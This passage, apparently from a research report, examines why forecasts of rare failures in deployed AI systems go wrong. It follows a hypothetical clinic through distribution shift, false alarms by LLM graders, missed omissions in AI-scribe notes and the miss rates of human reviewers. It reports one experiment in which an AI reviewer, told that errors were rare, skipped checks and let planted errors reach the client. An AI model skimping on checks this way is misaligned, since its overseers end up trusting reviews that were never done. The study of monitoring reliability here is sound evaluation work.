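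Suppose one message in 10,000 comes from someone caring for a patient on home dialysis, and the clinics' system drafts a dangerous reply to half of these messages. A test of 1,000 messages has a 90% chance of containing none of them. The line in the earlier example puts the risk for the one-in-10,000 message at 4.6%, but the actual risk is 50%. If 20 such messages arrived in a month, the system would produce about ten dangerous drafts. A better way of drawing the line would not help, because ordinary messages carry no information about how the system handles dialysis.

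Schwarzer and Niekum therefore propose training the model so that its worst results follow the line. This reduced the squared forecast error by factors of 14 and about 60 in two artificial tasks, and by a median factor of 3.3 for one small model on the toxic prompts. But the training also needs examples, so it cannot make the worst results follow the line for a kind of message that is missing from the training set as well.

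A larger sample would eventually include the dialysis messages, but it would never include a failure that needs a tool the system does not yet have. Suppose the clinics plan to let the system issue repeat prescriptions. In tests without that tool, the probability of issuing a wrong prescription is zero for every message. The score $-\log(-\log 0)$ is minus infinity, so no line can be fitted to the scores. Three million clean tests would not limit the new failure's rate either. Importance sampling also fails, even if a tester builds the tool and finds the failure, because the test conversation could not have occurred in the old traffic. Its $p(x)$ is zero, so the failure gets a weight of zero.

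Jones and colleagues state that they studied only an increase in the number of queries, not such changes. The clinics can partly address this by giving the model a simulated prescription tool and rescoring last month's messages. That would cover requests patients already make, but not the ones they will start to make once they know the system can issue prescriptions.

A new group of users needs a separate test. Suppose nurses in care homes will soon send 1% of the messages, or 2,000 a month. The clinics can't bound how often the system fails nurses by testing patients' messages, however many they test. If they run a pilot with 300 nurses' messages and find no dangerous drafts, the rule of three gives a bound of 1% for this group, or up to 20 dangerous drafts a month. They would add that to the bound for patients. If 20 is too many, they can collect more nurses' messages to test.

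## Errors made by automated graders

A replay or a large test produces far more replies than people can read, so developers usually have a language model grade them. The third premise is that these labels are right. A grader can label almost every reply correctly and still badly misestimate how often a rare failure occurs, because wrongly flagging even a small share of the many sound replies can greatly inflate the count.

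The clinics' system drafts a dangerous reply 0.1% of the time. Suppose a grader catches 80% of the dangerous drafts and wrongly flags 0.5% of the sound ones. In a month, it would produce these flags:

| | Drafts | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 200 | 160 |
| Sound | 199,800 | 999 |
| Total | 200,000 | 1,159 |

The measured failure rate is 1,159 out of 200,000, or 0.58%, almost six times the true rate. Only 14% of the flagged cases are real failures. If a new model halved the true rate, the measured rate would fall only from 0.58% to 0.54%, so the clinics could easily overlook a large improvement.

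Standard validation would not reveal this. On a test set of 100 dangerous and 100 sound drafts, this grader would flag 80 of the dangerous ones and probably none of the sound ones. Overall accuracy is also a poor guide, because the grader labels 99.5% of the month's drafts correctly, but a program that never flagged anything would score 99.9%.

Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues (2026), in *When Evaluators Cry Wolf*, describe false alarms from automated graders at MagicSchool, a company that makes AI tools for teachers and pupils. The graders flagged 140,000 failures in six months, and a second model did not confirm 94% of them. On a benchmark of difficult cases, 24 of the graders' 4,002 flags marked real failures. The team then chose the best model for each grader, made many graders flag a reply only if several runs agreed, and rewrote the instructions to cover only clear failures. Afterwards,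 43 of 88 flags marked real failures, and the graders still caught all 570 failures the team had planted.

The planted failures were deliberately obvious, so they do not show how many subtle failures the graders now miss. For some failure modes, such as excessive praise, the new instructions also tell graders to count the fault only if it dominates the whole reply. The clinics could not use that rule, because one wrong dose makes an otherwise excellent draft dangerous.

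### Correcting the measured rate

If the grader's error rates are known, simple algebra recovers the true failure rate. Let $\pi$ be the true rate, $m$ the grader's miss rate and $f$ its false alarm rate. The flags consist of the failures it catches and the sound replies it wrongly flags, so the measured rate is

$$a = (1-m)\pi + f(1-\pi)$$

Solving for $\pi$ gives

$$\pi = \frac{a-f}{1-m-f}$$

Rogan and Gladen published this correction for medical screening tests in 1978, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for language-model graders. For the clinics, it gives (0.005795 − 0.005) / (1 − 0.2 − 0.005), which is exactly 0.1%.

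The correction works so well here only because the example gives the exact error rates. In practice, the clinics would have to estimate them. If the grader flagged 10 of 2,000 drafts that clinicians had found to be sound, the estimated false positive rate would be 0.5%, with a 95% interval of 0.24% to 0.92%. The corrected rate varies widely over that range.

| True false alarm rate | Corrected failure rate | Dangerous drafts a month |
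|---|---|---|
| 0.24% | 0.43% | about 850 |
| 0.40% | 0.23% | about 450 |
| 0.50% | 0.10% | 200 |
| 0.92% | below zero | none |

A negative result means that false alarms alone could account for all the flags. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applies the correction to AI reviews of scientific papers and replaces negative results with zero. This is reasonable, but a zero produced this way is not evidence that there are no failures.

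Lee and colleagues also give a formula for the variance of the corrected rate. With $N$ graded drafts, and with $n_s$ sound drafts and $n_f$ failures that people have labelled to measure the grader's errors, it is approximately

$$\frac{\dfrac{a(1-a)}{N} + (1-\pi)^2\dfrac{f(1-f)}{n_s} + \pi^2\dfrac{m(1-m)}{n_f}}{(1-m-f)^2}$$

For the clinics, with 2,000 labelled sound drafts and 100 labelled failures, the middle term makes up about 99% of the total, so grading more drafts would hardly help. To estimate the failure rate to within 0.05 percentage points, clinicians would have to label about 120,000 sound drafts. But if they read 120,000 random drafts, they could count the dangerous ones and know the rate to within 0.02 points without a grader.

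Epidemiologists faced the same problem early in the Covid-19 pandemic. In *Estimation of Covid-19 Prevalence from Serology Tests*, Toulis (2020) re-examined a survey in Santa Clara, California, in which 50 of 3,330 people (1.5%) tested positive for antibodies. The test had given two false positives in 401 samples known to be negative, so its false positive rate could have been anywhere from 0.06% to 1.79%. A false positive rate of 1.5% would explain all 50 positive results. Toulis concluded that California surveys of this kind were compatible with a prevalence of 0% to 2%.

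Unlike the epidemiologists, the clinics can check whether each flagged case is real. Reading 1,159 flagged drafts at a minute each takes about 19 hours. Clinicians would confirm 160 and discard the rest, so the false alarm rate would no longer affect the estimate. Dividing 160 by the 80% of real cases that the grader catches gives a total of 200. An error in the miss rate now does limited harm, since the true number is 229 if the grader catches 70% of real cases and 178 if it catches 90%.

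This method still needs a reasonable estimate of the miss rate, which the flags cannot provide. A very low flag rate does limit the false alarm rate. If a grader flags one reply in 100,000, at most one in 100,000 of those replies was a false alarm. But a grader that missed nearly every failure would produce the same low rate. Measuring misses requires testing the grader on known failures.

### Clinical notes with planted errors

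*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) examines AI scribes, which write a clinical note from a recording of a consultation. A scribe can add or alter something, such as recording an examination that never took place, or leave something out, such as an allergy. In three published audits, omissions made up 54% to 86% of all errors.

The researchers audited 98 notes written by clinicians and found that every one differed materially from the transcript, so they could not use such notes as the standard. Instead, they used language models to list the facts in each transcript and to repair the note until it agreed with the list. They then copied each repaired note and planted one error in the copy, so the two notes in each pair differed only by that error. Of the 495 pairs in the main test, 293 had an omission and 202 had added or altered content.

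Only 71 of 126 attempts to create an omission by removing every trace of a fact from a note passed verification. Most of the others failed because the fact still appeared elsewhere in the note or the edited text no longer read naturally.

Fox and colleagues tested eight grader designs, covering every combination of three choices. The grader checked a note for accuracy alone or for both accuracy and completeness, gave a yes-or-no verdict or a score from 0 to 10, and answered either once or eight times, with the eight answers combined. The researchers measured how often each design rated a flawed note below the same note without the flaw. They counted a tie as half a success, so guessing would score 50%. The designs scored 79% to 94% on notes with added or altered content but only 50% to 63% on notes with omissions.

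The graders did even worse without an error-free version of the same note for comparison, which they would not have in actual use. Two designs flagged 40% to 42% of the notes with omissions, but they also flagged 32% of the error-free notes. The other six barely distinguished the two groups. The likely reason is that graders can check a false statement against the transcript, while an omission leaves nothing in the note to check. Physicians in a separate study did not show this difference between false statements and omissions.

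Most attempts to fix the problem failed. Asking about completeness, using scores and asking eight times each improved the ranking of omissions by about four or five percentage points on average, but none made any design usable on single notes. One prompt, from the researchers' own working grader, contained a line stating that omissions were not errors. Deleting that line reduced detection from 16% to 13%, while adding an instruction to report important omissions raised it to 26%. All three versions flagged 12% of clean notes. An automatic prompt-rewriting program found a prompt that ranked omissions 5.2 points better than the original on the notes used to choose it, but 2.3 points worse on new notes.

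The successful methods changed the task from looking for gaps to looking for particular facts. In the first method, a model lists the important facts from the transcript without seeing the note. A second step grades how serious it would be to omit each fact, and a third checks whether each fact is in the note. The system flags the note if any critical fact is missing. The second method combines the listing and checking in one prompt and lets the model reason. The rewriting program had found this prompt earlier, but it hardly worked with reasoning turned off.

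| Grader | Planted omissions caught | Clean twins flagged | Real notes with omissions flagged | Other real notes flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of the eight designs | 8.3% | 6.5% | 29.9% | 9.8% |
| Separate check of each fact | 24.6% | 2.7% | 51.7% | 22.4% |
| List and check in one prompt | 36.9% | 6.2% | 85.1% | 44.2% |

About a third of the first method's improvement in ranking comes from having the list, and the rest comes from requiring a verdict on each fact. One missing fact among about 38 hardly changes the average of the verdicts, so a cut-off on that average caught 7.6% of omissions in a subset of the notes. Flagging any missing critical fact caught 20.6% of them with the same number of false alarms.

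Even so, the better method misses nearly two thirds of the planted omissions. If another part of the note repeats the missing fact, the separate checks catch none of 57 cases and the single prompt catches four. The separate checks are also much worse than ordinary graders at recognising added content, so a developer would need both kinds of grader.

The results also depend on the model. All eight designs used one GPT-family model with reasoning turned off. A Gemini model, whose reasoning could not be turned off completely, caught 20% of omissions and flagged 2% of clean notes when given a single question about accuracy and completeness. It still ranked added or altered content far better (96%) than omissions (68%).

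Detection and false-alarm rates were both higher on real notes, as the last two columns of the table show. Fox and colleagues ran three graders on 261 notes from commercial scribes. An earlier audit had confirmed an omission in 87 of them, and the other 174 had no known error. Real notes leave out more than the clean twins do, so some of the "false" alarms are probably omissions that the audit missed. With a new cut-off, the single prompt flagged 32% of the notes with confirmed omissions and 5% of the others. The researchers chose that cut-off using the same notes, so the prompt would probably do somewhat worse on new ones.

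The single prompt flagged 151 of the 261 real notes, or 58%. Applying the Rogan-Gladen correction with the error rates from the planted notes gives (0.58 − 0.06) / (0.37 − 0.06), an impossible estimate that about 170% of the notes have an omission.

### Telling a grader how common errors are

A grader's miss rate can also depend on how many errors it expects. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) had Claude Sonnet 5.5 review financial briefs drafted by Claude Haiku 5.5. Each brief gave nine figures from company filings, and Lijo planted one wrong figure in some of the briefs. The reviewer could look up one line of a filing at a time. The prompt counted each lookup as 3 minutes and each error that reached the client as 600 minutes. Checking all nine lines therefore counted as 27 minutes, which was worthwhile if more than 27/600, or 4.5%, of the briefs contained an error.

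The reviewer mostly followed that arithmetic. When Lijo truthfully told it that 2% of briefs had errors, it checked nothing in three quarters of its reviews. At 5% it checked every line in just over half of its reviews, and at 10% or more it checked every line in all of them. Only 4% of the 120 reviews were partial checks, although in a separate test a single lookup caught about a third of the planted errors.

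Lijo then gave the reviewer 40 briefs, 12 of them with a planted error, and varied what it was told about the error rate.

| Stated error rate | Reviews with no lookups | Planted errors that escaped |
|---|---|---|
| 30% (correct) | 0 of 40 | 0 of 12 |
| 3% | 29 of 40 | 9 of 12 |
| 3%, with a warning to treat the figure as unverified | at least 26 of 40 | 7 of 12 |

With the false 3% figure, 22.5% of all briefs reached the client with an error. The reviewer corrected every error that its lookups exposed, so it missed errors only because it checked too little. The warning made little difference. In 26 reviews, the model wrote that the 3% figure was unverified and then checked nothing.

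This small experiment used one model with explicit costs in its prompt, and it tested the effect of a stated error rate rather than of long experience with rare errors. But it shows how the clinics could underestimate a grader's miss rate. If they validate the grader on a set in which it expects many failures, they measure its miss rate when it checks carefully. If they then tell it that only 0.1% of drafts are dangerous, a grader with these costs would check nothing, and the lack of flags would seem to confirm the low rate. The simplest precaution is to leave the expected rate out of the prompt and require the same checks every time. When Lijo told the reviewer nothing about the drafter's reliability, it checked every line of all 20 drafts it received.

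### Validating a grader for each failure mode

Like the clinicians' miss rate, a grader's overall miss rate is valid only for one mix of failures. Suppose the clinics' grader catches 90% of wrong doses but only 25% of overlooked emergencies, and clinicians read every draft it flags. With 100 failures of each kind, the grader catches 115 of 200, or 57.5%. After the update in the earlier example, there are 50 wrong doses and 150 overlooked emergencies, and the grader catches about 83. If the clinics still divide by 57.5%, they estimate about 143 dangerous drafts and report a fall of more than a quarter, although there are still 200.

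A real grader's detection rate can differ this much between failure modes. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, planted 357 errors in 30 scientific papers. With detailed instructions, GPT-5.5 found 80% of the numerical errors in astrophysics papers but 18% of the errors in how those papers described the work they cited. In machine-learning papers, it found nearly 60% of the citation errors. They suggest that the models know the machine-learning literature better. However, a different model planted the errors in each field, which may explain some of the difference.

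The clinics should test the grader on each failure mode separately, using real drafts from their own system where possible. For failures too rare to collect, they can plant errors in drafts. For each mode, they should report the number of failures tested and the number caught, along with the number of sound drafts tested and the number wrongly flagged. Readers can then work out how uncertain the rates are. For example, if the grader catches 12 of 50 overlooked emergencies, its true detection rate could be anywhere from about 13% to 38%.

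They also need to repeat the test on drafts from each new model, because a grader's error rates can differ between models. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared two models on biology questions. Gemma 3 was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but a grader's raw labels put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with the same error rates increased the apparent gap to 33 points, because the grader was much worse at judging Gemma's answers. Such differences matter more when failures are rare. If the clinics' grader wrongly flags 0.5% of the old model's sound drafts and 0.7% of the new model's, the measured failure rate rises by 0.2 points, twice the true failure rate, even if the new model is no more dangerous. Changing the grader itself can have a larger effect. When a vendor updated one of MagicSchool's graders, the measured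 pass rate for factual accuracy fell from 97% to 11% in a day.

Finally, a correct label is useful only if it reaches someone. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied an AI agent that takes food and drink orders. An automated gate passed all 100 conversations in one batch, although human reviewers confirmed 23 defects in them. In a set of 220 conversations, the grader noted a possible bug in 125, but the gate passed all 220. The gate failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, did not reply or broke a fixed rule, and it did not use the grader's notes. A test of the grader alone would not have found this fault. The clinics could find a similar fault by putting a few known dangerous drafts through the whole system and counting how many reach a clinician with a flag.

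## How often human reviewers miss an AI system's errors

A dangerous draft does no harm if the clinician who reads it notices the error. The fourth premise is that reviewers catch the share of failures the forecast assumes. Published miss rates range from under 10% to about 75%, so the clinics, with 200 dangerous drafts a month, could forecast that reviewers will miss as few as 17 of them or as many as 150, depending on which rate they use.

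The experiment most like the clinics' own work is at the bad end of that range. In 2025 Biro and colleagues planted errors in AI-drafted messages to patients and had physicians review the messages. According to Fox and colleagues, the physicians caught only about a quarter to a third of the errors, and caught omissions about as often as factual errors. *For the record*, a review of research on AI scribes (O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues, 2026), suggests instead that omissions may be harder for people to spot. Both could be right, because a reviewer can usually keep a patient's message in mind while reading the reply, but not a whole consultation.

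The clinics' invented miss rate of 70% is therefore not pessimistic. Experimenters have to plant enough errors to measure a miss rate, so Biro's physicians almost certainly saw errors far more often than once in 1,000 drafts. People tend to miss more errors when errors are rarer. But a physician who knows that no patient will read the message may take less care than usual.

### Thirty-six people and a coding agent

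Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, recorded in more detail how review goes wrong. Each of 36 people used an AI coding agent for six short Python tasks. The agent's code was correct in two tasks and visibly failed the supplied checks in another two. In the remaining two, the code passed the checks but had a silent defect that broke one of the stated requirements. The instructions said that the checks covered only basic functions. Participants could read, run and edit the code, and question the agent about it.

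Reviewers left 43 of 71 silent defects (61%) unresolved. In 34 of those 43 cases (79%), they rated their confidence in the final code at 4 or 5 out of 5. Average confidence was only slightly higher when they had fixed the defect, so a manager could not find the bad reviews by asking reviewers how confident they were.

| What happened to the unresolved defects | Number |
|---|---|
| The participant relied on the supplied checks alone | 6 |
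| The participant made only general checks, such as rerunning the example | 23 |
| The participant tested for a plausible but different fault | 5 |
| A test exposed the defect, but the participant did not recognise it | 5 |
| The participant recognised the defect but did not fix it | 4 |

Most participants who missed a defect had done some checking, but had not run a test that would have exposed it. In one task, the code had to keep a running total of a customer's charges, and the agent's version ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example could miss this, and so could a sensible test with a cancelled charge. Entering a charge and an equal refund would reveal it, because the total should then be zero.

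The participants noticed the last four defects in the table, so these are not strictly misses. Leaving them out gives a miss rate of 55%. The clinics would want the higher figure, which includes them, for their formula, because a clinician who senses that a draft is wrong and sends it anyway has not protected the patient.

The miss rate varied widely between tasks. Participants fixed 75% of the defects in the billing task but only 8% in the hardest one, although both were short functions and the pilot sessions had shown no such gap. These percentages are rough because only about a dozen people encountered each defect. Still, a different set of six defects could have substantially raised or lowered the overall miss rate.

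Reviewers with more skill in Python fixed more of the silent defects. Beginners fixed 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. If the same holds in medicine, the clinics should choose reviewers for their knowledge of drugs and emergencies rather than their experience with the system.

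Participants saw their results after the first three tasks, and the share of silent defects they fixed then rose from 28% to 51%. They were no more likely to do extra checks, but more of the checks exposed the defect and more people understood what they saw. One participant said that failing a task had suggested "there might be a trap in the questions". Reviewers at work do not usually know that somebody has set traps, so the first-round miss rate of 72% may be closer to ordinary review than the overall 61%, although some of the improvement could be due to practice.

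Participants also seemed to be more careful after a visible failure, but only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects (50%) that came immediately after one, but only 1 of 11 (9%) when a task with correct code came in between. (The paper's other totals imply 13 fixes rather than 12, which changes little.) Dissanayake and colleagues call this pattern suggestive, but there is reason for more doubt. If the effect of the failure had merely worn off, detection should have returned to 39%, the rate before any visible failure in the round, rather than falling to 9%. Only six people supplied those 11 results, so much of the drop probably reflects who they were, or chance.

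### Why people miss more when errors are rare

The low-prevalence effect is the rise in people's miss rate when the thing they are looking for becomes rare. In the experiment that made it well known, Wolfe and colleagues (2005) reduced the share of displays containing a target from 50% to 1%, and the miss rate rose from 7% to 30%. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota, 2025) describes the usual explanation, which is that when targets are rare, people give up searching sooner and want stronger evidence before they will say that a target is there.

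To study the second part, psychologists separate a reviewer's sensitivity from the reviewer's decision criterion. Suppose each draft gives a clinician some level of suspicion. Suspicion of sound drafts follows a bell curve, and suspicion of dangerous drafts follows another bell curve of the same width, further up the scale. Sensitivity, written $d'$, is the distance between the centres of the two curves, measured in standard deviations. The criterion, $c$, is the level of suspicion at which the clinician flags a draft, measured from the midpoint between the curves. If $H$ is the share of dangerous drafts the clinician flags, $F$ is the false alarm rate and $z$ converts a share into standard deviations on the normal curve, then

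$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[z(H) + z(F)\bigr]$$

The clinics' reviewers flag 30% of dangerous drafts and 2% of sound ones. That gives $d' = -0.52 + 2.05 = 1.53$ and $c = 1.29$. Suppose the same clinicians do a training exercise in which half the drafts are dangerous, and they move their criterion to the midpoint.

| | Training exercise | Monthly queue |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | 50% | 0.1% |
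| Sensitivity | 1.53 | 1.53 |
| Criterion | 0 | 1.29 |
| Miss rate | 22% | 70% |
| False alarm rate | 22% | 2% |

The clinicians distinguish dangerous drafts from sound ones equally well in both columns. A manager who used the miss rate from the exercise would forecast that reviewers would miss 44 dangerous drafts a month, but the actual number would be 140.

The higher criterion reflects how rare dangerous drafts are, not carelessness. With these curves, a draft exactly at the clinicians' criterion is $e^{d'c}$, or about seven, times as likely to turn up among dangerous drafts as among sound ones. But sound drafts outnumber dangerous ones by 999 to 1, so about 139 drafts at the criterion are sound for every dangerous one. Flagging them makes sense only if a miss is at least 139 times as bad as a false alarm. A clinician who only wanted to make as few mistakes as possible would approve almost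 every draft.

Without becoming more sensitive, the clinicians could halve their miss rate to 35% by lowering their criterion, but their false alarm rate would rise to about 13%. They would stop 70 more dangerous drafts a month and flag about 21,000 more sound ones.

Kunar and colleagues produced this trade-off in an experiment. Untrained volunteers searched 500 mammograms, 4% of which contained a cancer. After each block of images, the researchers falsely told one group that they were missing about 40% of the cancers, when most people missed 20%. This group missed fewer cancers than volunteers who got no feedback, but raised more false alarms and was no better at telling mammograms with cancer from those without. In a later experiment, volunteers missed fewer cancers when the instructions stressed the medical importance of the task. Asking volunteers to sign a pledge to do their best reduced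 misses in a search for letters but not in mammograms.

### What 29 publications show about feedback

The evidence that rarity moves the criterion is strong. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Each compared searches where targets appeared in 1% to 30% of displays with searches where they appeared in about half. When targets were rare, the criterion rose by 1.8 standard deviations on average (95% interval 1.5 to 2.1). The difference in sensitivity was 0.13, too small to distinguish from zero. The criterion shift in professional searchers, such as radiologists and airport screeners, was not reliably different from the shift in novices, so the clinics should not count on training to remove the effect.

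The shift was about one standard deviation larger when people learned after every trial whether they had been right. When targets are rare, this feedback nearly always confirms that the person was right to report nothing, which teaches them how rare targets are. Without feedback the shift is smaller, and in some tasks where people sort one item at a time it reverses, so that they start to count milder cases as members of the rare category when that category becomes rarer. Feedback summaries after each block of trials had no reliable effect, but all six estimates came from one publication.

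Caruso and colleagues conclude that laboratory studies with constant feedback may overstate the effect in workplaces. That would apply to the clinics, where a clinician who approves a dangerous draft may never find out. The average is also uncertain because smaller studies found larger shifts, a common sign that studies with weak results went unpublished, and because fewer than half of about 140 eligible comparisons had usable data. Most of the low-prevalence conditions had targets in 2% to 5% of displays. The clinics' 0.1% is far below that range, and the miss rate there could be higher than any of these experiments suggest.

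A large miss rate can occur without feedback, though. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, reanalysed an experiment in which students sorted pictures of white blood cells into cancerous and healthy. The students got feedback only during practice, but before each block the researchers told them what share of the cells would be cancerous. When the share was 10%, the students missed 51% of the cancerous cells. Clinicians who know that the system is usually right are in a similar position.

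### When many people label rare cases

Epping and colleagues then ran a field experiment on DiagnosUs, an online platform where people label medical images for prizes. The 290 participants sorted the same kind of cells, and 20% of the unlabelled images were cancerous. A third of the images had known answers and came with feedback. For some participants, 20% of these feedback images were cancerous, the same share as among the unlabelled images. For others, 50% were.

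With matching feedback, individuals missed about 35% to 40% of the cancerous cells in the unlabelled images. With balanced feedback, they missed fewer and raised more false alarms, although the unlabelled images had not changed. The experiment shows that people's expectations affect the miss rate even when the true prevalence stays fixed. It also shows that an employer can change those expectations, which is what seeding errors is meant to do.

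Adding reviewers is a less reliable remedy. In the student experiment, a majority vote lowered the miss rate in most conditions but raised it at 10% prevalence, where the typical student missed more than half of the cancerous cells. If three clinicians each independently miss 70% of dangerous drafts, a majority vote misses a draft when at least two of them do, which happens with probability $0.7^3 + 3 \times 0.7^2 \times 0.3$, or 78%. If instead two clinicians read each draft and either can stop it, the miss rate falls to 49%. Kunar and colleagues report that reading by two people did reduce the low-prevalence effect in earlier experiments. Even 49% is optimistic for the clinics, because a dangerous draft that one clinician misses is more likely than average to be missed by the next.

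The best results on the platform came from asking people how likely each cell was to be cancerous, rather than asking for a yes or no. Epping and colleagues checked the estimates against images with known diagnoses, found that they were too low, and corrected the rest accordingly. The correction works because people had noticed more than their yes-or-no answers revealed. Averages of nine corrected estimates missed about 9% of the cancerous cells, with a false alarm rate of about 3%, while majority votes from nine yes-or-no answers missed 28%.

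These results also apply to measuring the failure rate, because the people who label drafts for that purpose see dangerous ones as rarely as the reviewers do. If they too missed 70% of the dangerous drafts, they would count only 60 a month, and the clinics would forecast 42 escapes instead of 140.

### From pictures to prose and code

Participants in the publications that Caruso and colleagues combined looked at medical images, luggage scans, objects, shapes and letters, and none of the publications is about reading prose or code. But the explanation for the effect doesn't depend on pictures. Like a radiologist searching an image, a clinician checking a draft can stop early and can want more evidence before rejecting it. In interviews that Dissanayake and colleagues held before their experiment, one person described examining an AI system's work at first, then deciding to "let it do it" once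 it seemed reliable. A language model reviewing financial briefs mostly stopped looking figures up when Lijo told it that errors were rare, though this is only a hint about how people behave.

Kunar and colleagues chose cancers that anyone could recognise by looking straight at them, but a wrong dose looks just like a right one until the clinician compares it with the record. Reading every word of a draft may therefore give the clinician no more reason to suspect an error. This is low sensitivity in the sense used above, and lowering the criterion does little to improve it.

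The coding experiment supports the same conclusion. Errors were common, with a silent defect in a third of the tasks and a visible failure in another third, yet participants left 61% of the silent defects unresolved. In 34 of the 43 unresolved cases, they never saw a result that would have exposed the defect, so more suspicion would have helped only if it had led them to the right test.

A trial could test directly whether clinicians miss more errors in text when errors are rare, by mixing the same flawed drafts with a few sound ones for some clinicians and with many for others. Without such a result, it is safer to assume that they do. The clinics should then treat the miss rate from a trial with frequent errors as a minimum for their own queue.

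### Automation bias and fatigue

A reviewer might approve a bad draft for several reasons, one of which is that errors are rare. The low-prevalence effect, the tendency to miss things more often when they are rare, can occur without an automated system, as when people search for letters on a screen. Automation bias is the tendency to defer to an automated system's answer instead of looking for independent evidence, and it can occur even when errors are common. Fatigue is another reason, and it depends on how long the reviewer has been working.

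In the clinics, all of these would act on the same clinician at once. To separate them, the managers would have to change one thing at a time:

- To measure automation bias, they could give clinicians identical drafts and tell half of them that a colleague wrote the drafts.
- To measure the low-prevalence effect, they could keep the stated author the same and change how many drafts contain errors.
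- To measure fatigue, they could compare equally difficult drafts from the first and last hours of a shift.

These problems need different remedies. Hiding the system's recommendation until the clinician has formed a view might reduce automation bias, but it would not address rarity. Shorter shifts would not help with either problem.

The coding experiment showed signs of automation bias but did not measure it. One participant, despite the instructions, assumed the code was correct because the checks had passed. Another mostly asked the agent itself to handle unusual cases. Nobody reviewed the same code without an agent or a set of passing checks, so Dissanayake and colleagues could not say how many defects people would have found on their own.

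There is less evidence on fatigue. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) collects comments from software developers. One reports that a few hours of reading AI-generated code is more draining than writing code for twice as long. Other comments suggest that polished code gets through review faster because reviewers pay less attention to it. These are opinions, not supported by a count of missed errors. In the coding experiment, participants did better in the second half of the session, but the session had only six short tasks and was much shorter than a working day. Kunar and colleagues cite research suggesting that the decline in attention seen in laboratories may not occur when professionals read mammograms, perhaps because the work motivates them.

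### Face recognition, and other reviews that worked

Reviewers did much better in an experiment on face recognition, in which they also did not see the machine's decisions. A face recognition algorithm scores how similar two photographs are and declares a match if the score passes a threshold. A stricter threshold produces fewer false matches, but the faces in the remaining false matches look more alike. In *Detection of false positives by human reviewers*, Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026) took pairs of different people whom four commercial algorithms had wrongly matched. They showed each of 801 untrained volunteers 12 pairs from one algorithm, nine of them false matches, and asked whether each pair showed the same person.

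The volunteers missed 8.5% of the false matches from the loosest range of settings and 21% of those from the strictest. These figures count "not sure" as a catch. The researchers picked the most similar faces in each range, so the typical false match should be easier to spot. Because the volunteers did not know what the algorithm had decided, automation bias could not affect their answers. Operators at a border or police station often do see the decision and would probably miss more.

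The miss rate also depended on which algorithm had made the error, although all four were about equally accurate. At the strictest settings, the sensitivity and criterion that Edakoth and colleagues report for each algorithm imply miss rates of about 17% for two of them, 24% for the third and 29% for the fourth. When the clinics replace one model with another, clinicians could therefore find the new model's errors much harder or easier to catch, even if both models fail equally often. But each algorithm contributed only three pairs at each level. About 200 people judged each pair, so the miss rates are precise for those faces but much less reliable as a guide to the same algorithm's other false matches.

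The volunteers performed well here, but they also rejected a third of the true matches. Three quarters of the pairs they saw were false matches, which Edakoth and colleagues acknowledge may have inclined the volunteers to answer "different". An operator who sees almost only correct matches would probably lean the other way, raising fewer false alarms and missing more impostors.

In another example of effective review, O'Kane and colleagues report that human review reduced clinically significant errors in notes produced by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. They do not state the unit, but if these are shares of notes, review removed all the significant errors from about seven of every eight affected notes. Errors were so common that reviewers had good reason to expect them. Many speech-recognition errors also produce nonsensical phrases, which a reader can catch without checking anything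 else.

In both cases the reviewer had the evidence in front of them and a narrow question to answer. The clinics could make some of their own review more like this by showing the recorded dose beside the drafted one, so that the reviewer compares two numbers instead of looking for anything wrong with the letter. This would not help with overlooked emergencies, or when the recorded dose was itself wrong.

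### The published rates side by side

The table gives each miss rate with the conditions that produced it. Where a row cites a work that describes someone else's experiment, a dash marks a detail that work leaves out.

| Source | Reviewers and task | Errors | Prevalence | Sample | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biro and colleagues, as summarised by Fox and colleagues | Physicians reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients | Planted factual errors and omissions | – | – | About 67% to 75% |
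| Dissanayake and colleagues | People with basic to advanced Python, supervising a coding agent | Silent defects | A third of tasks, with another third failing visibly | 36 people, 71 defects | 61% unresolved |
| Edakoth and colleagues | Untrained volunteers comparing faces | False matches | 75% | 801 people, 33 false matches | 8.5% to 21% |
| Epping and colleagues, laboratory data | Students sorting blood cells | Cancerous cells | 10% | One of two groups drawn from 57 students | 51% |
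| Epping and colleagues, field experiment | Online labellers sorting blood cells, with matching feedback | Cancerous cells | 20% | 150 people | About 35% to 40% |
| Wolfe and colleagues, as summarised by Kunar and colleagues | Visual search in a laboratory | Targets in a display | 50%, then 1% | – | 7%, then 30% |
| O´Kane and colleagues | Human review of speech-recognition notes | Clinically significant errors | 63.6% before review | – | About 12%, if counted by note |

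No single average represents these figures well. Weighting them by the number of judgements makes the result depend mostly on the largest study. The face experiment contains 7,209 judgements of false matches and the coding experiment contains 71 of silent defects, so pooling the two gives a miss rate of about 14%, almost exactly the result for faces. Weighting the two experiments equally gives about 37%, which is far too high for the faces and far too low for the code.

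The rates also define a miss differently. Programmers are counted as missing a defect that somebody noticed but failed to fix, while volunteers are counted as catching an error even if they were only unsure about a face. A miss rate also means little without the false alarm rate, because a reviewer can miss nothing by flagging everything. The clinicians in the earlier example missed 22% or 70% with the same ability.

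The clinics can still use the table to choose a starting estimate. The study of physicians reading messages to patients is the closest match in task, reviewers and type of error, and its miss rate implies that 133 to 150 errors a month would get past review. The face experiment is far larger and more precise, and it implies 17 to 42, but it tested a task that no clinician at the network performs.

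## Measuring the miss rate of a particular review process

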